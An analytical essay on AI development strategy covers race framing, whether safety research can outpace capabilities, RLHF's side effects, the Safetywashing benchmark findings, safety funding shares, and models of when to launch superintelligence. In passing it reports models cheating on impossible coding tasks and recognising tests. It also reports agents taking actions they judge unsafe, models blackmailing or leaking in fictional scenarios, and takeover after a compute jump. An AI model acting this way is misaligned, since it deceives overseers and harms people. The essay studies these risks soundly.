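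Secrecy has similar drawbacks. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it, arguing that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one magazine could reveal a secret that four governments had kept. A defender of having many developers would say the magazine was right to worry that the few people who control a powerful technology also decide what everyone else may know about it. A single AGI project would concentrate power in much the same way.

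There is also an engineering argument for having several AGIs. If the world depends on one AGI, a single hidden flaw, theft or bad leader could cause disaster. If there are several, the sound ones might detect and contain a faulty one, much as a network survives the loss of a machine.

Whether having more developers makes AGI safer depends on whether the world could recover from one team's failure. If other systems can contain a faulty AGI, having several keeps people from depending on a single set of designers. If they can't, each additional developer adds another chance of failure, and the network comparison doesn't hold. The case against many developers therefore depends on containment failing quickly and completely. Whether containment works may change over time, since today's systems are much easier to contain than a superintelligence would be.

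Outside researchers can scrutinize a system without building a rival to it, if its developer gives them access. A world with two or three developers and many well-funded inspectors could have much of the benefit of criticism with less pressure to skimp on safety. Power would be less spread out than with many developers, because an inspector can report a problem but can't offer the public a different AGI.

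### Whether calling it a race makes it one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is dangerous in itself. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry, distrust the other side and treat caution as weakness, and its rival can see it hurrying. Even people who study the dangers now commonly describe AI development as a race. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the risks to stability, describes a race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, and predicts that it will intensify.

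In the models, how much care a team takes depends on what it believes about its rivals and how badly it wants to beat them. Talk of a race could therefore do harm by making a distant rival seem close and increasing hostility. It can also hide the possibility that several countries might share the benefits, in which case coming second would not be so bad.

Some of the historical evidence supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start the British bomb project because he feared a German one, and later decided that he had overestimated the threat. In 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet boasting encouraged this belief. By 1961,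 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while they had 40.

Avoiding the word "race" would not remove the competition, though. Two companies that want the same customers have a reason to hurry whatever anyone calls it, and officials who refuse to discuss a race can't negotiate an end to one. The missile case suggests a more practical remedy, which is to find out how far the other side has got. In the models, this helps if the rivals turn out to be far apart, but it can make matters worse if they are close and a small lead would decide the race.

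## Whether safety research can go ahead of capabilities research

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) records an April 2012 exchange between Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Pei Wang, who was trying to build AGI at Temple University. Muehlhauser argued for differential progress, which means speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. Wang agreed that AGI was a potential existential risk and that a good outcome would take care. But he called differential progress wrong, because he thought nobody could learn to make AGI safe before learning how to build it.

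If Wang was right that safety research has to wait for capabilities research, the fourth premise is false. It could also be false if safety research goes well but makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell, and so brings AGI nearer by enough to cancel out the gain in safety.

### Education or design

Wang took intelligence to be the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system changes its goals as it gains experience, so its designers can't settle its later behaviour by choosing its first goals well. He compared designers to parents, who can't choose to have a baby who will never become a criminal but can try to bring the child up well. He expected people to learn how to educate machines mainly by dealing with "baby AGIs". He added that a system with ideal goals could still do damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

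He also argued that only actual AI research would show what kind of AGI people can build, and that banning research because of "imaginary risks" harms humanity as much as risky research does. He thought safety researchers were welcome to recruit people to their own work but had no grounds for asking anyone else to slow down.

Muehlhauser accepted that an AGI would keep changing its plans, but not that it would drift from its final goals. He relied on Bostrom's argument that a capable system has a reason to resist changes to its goals. He also denied that all safety research has to wait until there is an AGI to study, because the builders of any successful design will have to tell it what people want, and people don't know precisely what they want. Philosophers and computer scientists can already work on this problem. Wang doubted that humans would ever agree on an answer.

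Wang had also written that greater safety can come only from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether he thought the same of virology, where Ron Fouchier had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. Wang's principle implied that people should go on to find out how to make the virus even deadlier. Wang replied only that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

The comparison refutes the principle, since hardly anyone would accept it for viruses, but it doesn't settle the case of AGI. Everyone knew flu kills people, whereas in 2012 nobody could point to a dangerous AGI. Scientists who defend experiments like Fouchier's usually say they have to make a dangerous strain to learn how to stop it, and Wang gives much the same reason for wanting baby AGIs.

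A reader pointed out that Wang's argument gives little support to capabilities research either. If an AGI's character depends on its upbringing and nobody can guarantee the result, that may be a reason not to fund safety research, but it is hardly a reason to build AGI. The reader added that people are terrible at educating children. Another replied that most children grow up to be average rather than monstrous, and someone else asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

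### Build first, then study

Ben Goertzel had made a fuller case for building first in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very likely end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He expected the path to superhuman AGI to be fairly gradual.

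He also doubted that provable safety was possible. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise. Nobody can define "safety" precisely enough to prove that a machine has it. He thought an AGI that runs on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. One of his own designs, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power for anyone to build it.

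Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists and robot maids. Researchers would study the ethics and thinking of these systems and develop a theory from what they observed. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He was more worried about malicious people misusing the early systems than about the systems themselves. He also saw harm in delay, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure.

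The last step is the weak one. Goertzel says in the same post that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress, and he and Muehlhauser still agreed on this in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). If they are right, a pause was never a real option, and the plan amounts to building, studying and then carrying on whatever the studies find.

### What language models have changed

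Rough versions of Goertzel's helpers for scientists now exist, and experience with them has mostly supported his and Wang's view of how people would learn about safety. Researchers in 2012 could not have done most of the work now presented in conference safety sessions. Interpretability, the largest subject in those sessions, requires a model to examine. The theory of goal-directed agents, which is closer to what the Singularity Institute had in mind, barely appears. Wang's comparison with education has also held up fairly well, since developers now shape a chatbot's behaviour largely by rewarding good answers rather than by writing down its goals.

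But people who know how to build AGI won't necessarily soon know how to make it safe, even if Wang was right that nobody can make it safe without knowing how to build it. Experience with language models suggests a long delay. Companies trained and sold them before anyone could explain what happens inside them, and recent models still often cheat when a coding task is impossible.

How much the studying helps then depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a new generation of models appears every year, and researchers study the generations in order, taking 18 months to understand each one. When the fifth generation appears, they have finished with only the first two. The backlog is smaller if lessons carry over from one generation to the next, or if several teams work at once. But the finished work may not apply to the fifth generation if it can do something the second couldn't, such as recognising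 when it is being tested.

Some researchers go further and say that safety researchers must advance capabilities themselves to have the right systems to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this. The rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can study the results. This seems right to me as long as capabilities research is many times larger than safety research. Safety research's need for advanced models is a reason to give safety researchers access to them, but hardly a reason to subsidise building more.

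It is also unclear whether researchers need to know a design in detail. One alignment researcher expects AGI to resemble the brain, where the drives behind hunger, pain and friendship sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem while the cortex learns about the world. On that view, people can and should work out how to give an AGI decent motives before they discover how the cortex learns. This answers Wang only if someone can correctly guess the broad design of AGI, and this researcher's guess is that it won't be a language model.

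### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety technique to have become a standard part of commercial AI. People compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a safety project. He expected the simplest workable alignment plans to involve humans judging what an AI does, and he wanted a basic version running so that researchers could find out where it fails.

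OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, at the end of 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano defended his work that winter in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and critics argued with him in the comments. One critic said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The same critic said ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

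Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. He thought ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy for many more people to use, and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The evidence is unclear. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 by imitation and a later one with RLHF, and a commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the imitation version. But the versions may also have differed in their training data. The critic cited Microsoft's erratic chatbot, Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but this relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

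Once they compared numbers, the two were less far apart than they had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so that $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that. He thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought that this money aimed more directly at AGI than most and should count three to five times as heavily, which would turn one or two weeks into somewhere between three and ten. (All of these are guesses, as both sides said.)

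Christiano also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually without him. A commenter objected that his work then did no good either, since the safety benefits would also have arrived without him. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later. That is a fair answer, but by the same reasoning, any harm from RLHF arriving sooner matters just as much.

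The remaining question is whether RLHF brought safe AGI nearer by more than those few weeks. Christiano thought it did, because harder methods of supervision use the same ingredients and because researchers need working systems to observe a model misleading its overseers. Critics who think RLHF only teaches a model to look good would put the gain close to zero, and some add that it hides problems that would otherwise be visible. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. He did not think progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment.

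### How large a side effect would have to be

Christiano's more general argument was that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small. The made-up field from the two-rate model shows how much this matters. It has 60 people in safety and 940 in capabilities, and AGI is 20 years away while safety is 30 years away.

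If 40 more people join safety, the safety work takes 18 years and comes first. Even if each year of the newcomers' safety work also advances capabilities as much as a year of ordinary capabilities research, AGI arrives after 19.2 years and safety still comes first. The newcomers would increase the safety effort by two-thirds but the much larger capabilities effort by only about 4%. AGI would come first only if each newcomer contributed more than about 2.6 years of capabilities research for each year spent on safety.

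So safety research can have sizeable side effects on capabilities and still gain on capabilities research, provided that its results help make AGI safe. The danger comes from exceptional cases, such as Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models. He guessed that this work had put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI nearer by a few days, which is far more than an average capabilities researcher contributes. A funder can therefore be fairly relaxed about the typical safety project, but should look closely at any that would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

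### Making dangerous systems usable

In 2025 the physicist Michael Nielsen extended this worry from RLHF to most alignment work. He thinks superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever holds it, and that people concerned about it pay too much attention to whether it escapes human control. A deep understanding of nature leads to weapons as well as cures, and there may be a cheap way to destroy civilisation that a superintelligence could find for anyone who asked. He argues that alignment research makes a machine takeover less likely but also hastens the arrival of this power by making superintelligence a practical product.

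Nielsen adds that the market already supplies this kind of safety, because customers want systems that do as they're told. Nobody has the same commercial reason to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. One reply is that an aligned superintelligence could refuse to develop anything that human institutions can't cope with. Nielsen doesn't expect these refusals to last, because some developers won't build them in and other people will remove them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

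Another reply is that machines might take over using only ordinary robots and infrastructure, in which case somebody has to solve alignment anyway. I think Nielsen's argument is strongest against research that makes a system obey its user, because such a system will also obey a murderer. It has much less force against research on detecting deceptive models, which wouldn't help a murderer. The argument also shows that safety research could get well ahead on preventing loss of control and still leave deliberate misuse as dangerous as before.

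### A test for side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers measure their work's side effects on capabilities instead of arguing about them. They point out that safety and capability affect each other. Training a model on more data makes it more accurate and harder to fool. Training it on what users like may just make it cleverer, because users prefer clever models. A better safety score therefore doesn't show that a method has made the world safer.

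Hendrycks and Mazeika's test compares how much a method improves a safety score with how much it improves scores that track general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Suppose that, among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on a test of spotting unusual inputs. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two points on the spotting test has done no more than a better ordinary model would. A method that adds five points on the spotting test without changing accuracy has improved the balance between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the most cautious researchers should aim for no gain in general ability, and show that this is feasible for spotting unusual inputs.

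The test detects only side effects that appear in scores. Christiano thought that RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. If he was right, RLHF might pass the test, and the results would not reflect the investment that followed ChatGPT.

### The Safetywashing study

Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely existing safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one number per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are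 reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
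| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoids ruthless conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

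Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. For example, more capable models scored better on tests of moral knowledge but worse on some tests of behaviour.

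These correlations show how a safety score changes as models become more capable, not how much safety research speeds up capabilities. A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink without special effort, so safety researchers could work on something more useful. Separate safety research has most to add where the correlation is negative, because those problems get worse as models improve.

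Ren and colleagues' treatment of scalable oversight is easier to dispute. Researchers often test supervision methods on hard exam questions such as those in QuALITY, and Ren and colleagues conclude that many of these methods are capabilities research under another name. A defender could say that the questions are only material for an experiment on whether a weak supervisor gets better at judging a strong model's answers, and that a ranking of models by exam score doesn't measure that.

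### What later studies found

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later work has complicated its findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias score, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. This is a problem for the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, because a method could improve the balance between safety and capabilities on one benchmark but not on another meant to measure the same kind of safety.

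How closely a safety benchmark tracks capability also depends on the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, one measure of whether a model knows how sure to be, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another such measure had a correlation of only 0.20. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with general knowledge was 0.71. When it counted only how often a model recognised the safe records, the correlation was 0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

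Other evidence also suggests that some problems grow with capability. Wang and colleagues gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the models with more general knowledge behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44). The study is small and exploratory, and an apparent trade-off between two of its benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. It also reports that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which fits the gap between moral knowledge and behaviour that Ren and colleagues found.

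### Which kinds of research are separable

Some kinds of safety research are easier than others to pursue without advancing capabilities. The table orders them from easiest to hardest. This order is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured most of these effects directly.

| Kind of research | Example | Does it need advanced models? | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
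| Removing dangerous abilities | Making a model forget facts useful for biological weapons | Yes | Takes an ability away |
| Theory that fits any design | Working out what people want in a form a machine could use | No | Probably very small |
| Detecting trouble | Spotting inputs unlike anything in a model's training | Some of it | Small, if researchers check for it |
| Resisting attack | Blocking prompts that get round a model's safeguards | Yes | Adds little ability, but makes a product easier to sell |
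| Training on human approval | RLHF | Yes | Makes models much more useful and attracts investment |
| Improving accuracy in the name of safety | Raising a TruthfulQA score by training a larger model | Yes | The same as capabilities research |

Wang's objection applies most to theory, which can start at once and speeds up capabilities research little, but runs the greatest risk of being irrelevant to the AGI that people eventually build. The worry about side effects applies to RLHF, which needed capable models to be of much use and also made them better products. Removing dangerous knowledge has to wait for models that have some, and then slows down only misuse.

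Interpretability research might expose a model's hidden goal, or it might show engineers how to build a better model. It accounts for 28% of the conference safety papers, but Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Another 20% are about training models to behave as people intend, the kind of work with the best-documented side effects. The fourth premise is therefore either unmeasured or in some doubt for nearly half of the safety papers at the main conferences.

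## Whether to add safety research, slow capabilities research, or do both

The fifth premise is that the benefits of redirecting research towards safety, or of slowing capabilities research, outweigh the drawbacks. More safety research costs money and takes skilled people away from other work. Slowing AGI also delays any benefits it would bring, and some people could die of diseases that it would otherwise have helped cure in time. As a middle option, funders can keep spending on AI but favour its safer branches.

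### A minimum share for safety

In May 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors wrote in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Nothing published since suggests that a leading developer has come close. The highest estimate of safety's share of company papers is 16%, and by one count only 3.4% of staff at four companies work on safety. Those four companies would need nearly ten times as many safety staff to reach a third.

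In 2023 OpenAI made a smaller promise, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team broke up in the same month the *Science* article appeared, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received that share.

A company can meet a minimum share of staff working on safety by hiring safety researchers or by moving people from capabilities. In the hypothetical field described earlier, 60 people work on safety and 940 on capabilities, so safety research would take 30 years and AGI 20. If employers hire 410 more safety researchers, a third of the field works on safety. Safety research then takes under four years, and AGI still takes 20. If employers instead reach a third by moving existing staff, safety research takes 5.4 years and AGI takes 28. When budgets are fixed, a safety minimum therefore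 also slows capabilities research.

New researchers might get in each other's way, and some of the work may have to be done in sequence. But even if safety staff had to quadruple to double their output, the 470 safety researchers in the hiring example would finish in about 11 years, well before AGI.

The rule would be hard to enforce because "safety and ethical use" is so broad. A company could count content filters, or human-feedback training that it would have paid for anyway. A minimum share would mean much more if someone outside the company decided what counted.

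### Whether the field can absorb billions

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may soon grow far beyond this year's level, since the OpenAI Foundation holds about $180 billion in shares and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. One contributor to this year's debate argues that safety research can't use billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk and the field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. The contributor would put billions into mass media and political campaigns instead, which already have an industry that can spend the money, and build up research capacity in the meantime. The contributor also thinks laws matter more than further research, because without them a company can ignore any safety method it dislikes.

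The shortage of grantmakers looks fixable. Three people on Coefficient Giving's technical team gave out $140 million last year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 39 people could distribute the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, though $10 billion a year would take more than 200. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reported that the team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar. The funder is judging its own work, but this is some evidence that good projects haven't run out.

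Finding researchers is harder. Senior machine learning researchers at the leading companies mostly earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year, so hiring a thousand of them for safety would cost up to $1 billion annually before computing. The money exists, but it is much less clear that a thousand would come, or that enough people could supervise them. Each one who did come would leave a capabilities project, which makes this kind of hiring more valuable than training the same number of students. (The company would presumably try to replace them.)

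Safety research probably can't absorb billions next year, but it probably can over the next ten years. That limit is a reason to start expanding early, because a funder can't produce experienced supervisors in the year they are needed.

### Steering the money

Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors proposed in 2022 that governments consider technologies as a portfolio and influence the order in which they arrive. Like Bostrom's differential development, their proposal would delay dangerous technologies and bring forward protective ones, which either make a dangerous technology safer or limit the damage from its use. It would also favour substitutes that offer similar benefits at lower risk, such as wind power instead of coal.

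A government that wants better medicine could fund systems that design drugs or read scans as substitutes for general agents that might do both. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, similarly thinks narrow AI could plausibly help a lot with medicine and ageing, especially if developers gave it some of the effort they now put into autonomous agents. She would also move investment from large, poorly understood systems towards understanding them.

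Steering research toward safer substitutes for AGI gives up less than a general slowdown, but it works only if the substitutes are good enough. If a general model designs drugs better than a specialised one, hospitals will want the general model, and a subsidy for the specialised one will mostly pay for something nobody uses. Officials also have to know which branch of research is safe, and experts can disagree about that for a long time, as they have over human feedback. Steering public money also doesn't redirect private money, which pays for most AGI research.

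### How long it is worth waiting

Whether slowing capabilities research is worthwhile depends mainly on whose interests count. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* that advanced technology could support an immense number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous amount of potential good. Yet he concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise safety, not speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

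The risk of other disasters limits how long it makes sense to wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the odds of a good launch by a larger proportion than the other dangers reduce the odds of surviving the year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few per cent. He adds that selfish actors should accept even larger risks to save their own lives, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch.

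Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reconsiders the question from the standpoint of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die unless something changes. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

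When safety research can reduce the risk, there is a best time to launch:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is negative, the best time to launch is now. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula then gives a wait of eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%, because more people would die of ordinary causes during a longer wait than the added safety would save.

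The table compares these waits, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with waits for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. The last column applies Binder's rule with an invented risk of 0.1% a year from other existential dangers and the assumption that a successful launch would end those dangers.

| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall in that risk | Wait, for people now alive | The same, discounting the future by 3% a year | Wait, for long-term survival |
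|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | 170 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 217 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 9 years |

In the second row, a planner who cares about long-term survival waits 29 years and launches at a risk of under 1%. The two planners disagree about whether a person who will die next year has a stronger claim than people who may never exist, and neither is mistaken about AI. How much people value the near future also matters a lot when safety progress is slow. At a 95% risk with no safety progress, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula, but with 3% discounting it is best never to launch.

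Critics objected strongly to Bostrom's starting point. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Another critic noted that average life expectancy would rise slightly even if a launch killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live 1,400 years.

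In a reply that is evidently his, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom concedes that he wouldn't endorse the standpoint of existing people all things considered, and regards it as one part of a more complex view. He also warns in the paper that the results don't support any particular policy by themselves. But they do show that delay harms some people, and anyone who defends slowing capabilities research has to admit this.

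### Wealth, longer lives and acceptable risk

The economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious results by asking how much people value what AI would bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises living standards by g a year and carries a chance δ each year of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and it is worth using for a while. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, and society should shut it down at once.

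In the first case, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is always worth the same to them, however rich they already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a limit to how much people can gain from being richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the chance of extinction has reached 4%.

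In a second version, humanity faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, assuming that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
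| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding death. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. With γ at 2 or 3, that risk is mostly too high to accept for wealth alone but acceptable for a doubled lifespan.

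The case for taking the risk therefore depends on AGI being the only way to get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine and narrow AI halved the death rate without AGI, the highest acceptable risk under Jones's formula would fall from 29% to 4.3%, with γ at 2 and 10% growth. This makes Sandbrink's substitutes more valuable than they look, since a good one provides much of the benefit and also weakens the case for taking the risk.

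Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (again with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the planner gives great weight to every future person's extra years. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* only because the two papers consider different choices. Jones's planner must take the AI now or never have it. If people can wait a few decades and get the same longer lives at a lower risk, the reason for accepting a 91% risk disappears.

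Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to pauses. In 2025 he announced that an error in his code had caused it to miss the best overall answers. He said the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases. The error is a reason not to rely on any single number from these models.

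### Whether slowing would backfire

Overhang is the most common technical objection to a pause. If developers stop training larger models while chip factories keep running, unused computing power accumulates, and the first developer to resume can make a sudden jump. If the computing power available for training kept growing at its recent rate of four to five times a year, the first new model after a two-year pause could use 16 to 25 times as much as the last model before it. People would have no experience with the models in between. One critic of Grace's essay opposed a slowdown for this reason, arguing that such a jump could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

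The objection assumes that investors would keep buying chips during a pause, when nobody could use them for training. Some would, because existing models still need chips to serve customers, but much of the current spending is made in the expectation of more capable models and would probably stop. Even if developers caught up completely after the pause, AGI wouldn't arrive earlier than it would have without one, though the pause would have gained no time and the last steps would be larger. If they caught up only partly, the world would gain some time, but capabilities would still rise in larger jumps near the end.

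Grace discusses the same worry in the form of the claim that fast progress now means smoother progress later. She calls the claim plausible, but knows of no decisive analysis and thinks it could go either way. She says the same of a related argument, that a developer who can slow down for only a limited time should wait to do so until AI is more advanced and safety research is more productive.

Bostrom prefers the later pause, and advises moving fast towards AGI and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly in the weeks or months after developers can first build AGI, because they can finally study the real system. He then expects it to continue quickly for about a year and slow down as the easier problems run out. His plan has the same weakness as Goertzel's, since it asks people to stop when they are closest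 to the rewards of AGI. Moving fast also gives safety researchers little time to prepare the tests they would need during the pause.

He lists many other ways that a pause could go wrong. One that came too early could use up the public's patience. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and a temporary halt could become permanent if each generation of decision-makers found a reason to wait a little longer. Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt wild, and expects delay to be finite by default. The United States' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines gives some support to both views. The ban did end, but it lasted about thirty years, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

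Grace instead uses the strep A case to show that societies often slow valuable technologies out of caution. Her other examples include nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Finally, she argues that regulators need not understand AI to slow it, because clumsy rules often slow things down. That is true, but such rules might slow safety research just as much.

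She notes that an extra year would give eight billion people another year each, so only a tiny part of that time needs to go to something useful. Safety research and policy work would continue, and public opinion or relations between governments might change.

She also questions whether fear of losing a race is a good reason to hurry. In one of her games, two players each hold ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build AI. If either builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes the other's wealth. When the chance of disaster is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to build if each expects the other not to. A player should always build if the chance is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. She argues that anyone who assumes there is a race is therefore also making an assumption about how dangerous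 AI is.

### If the risk is low

Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe has little reason to accept any of these delays. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher to hold this view. He believes language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so he does not see the systems that alarm people as early versions of AGI. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He thinks humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build machines whose objectives include limits on what they may do.

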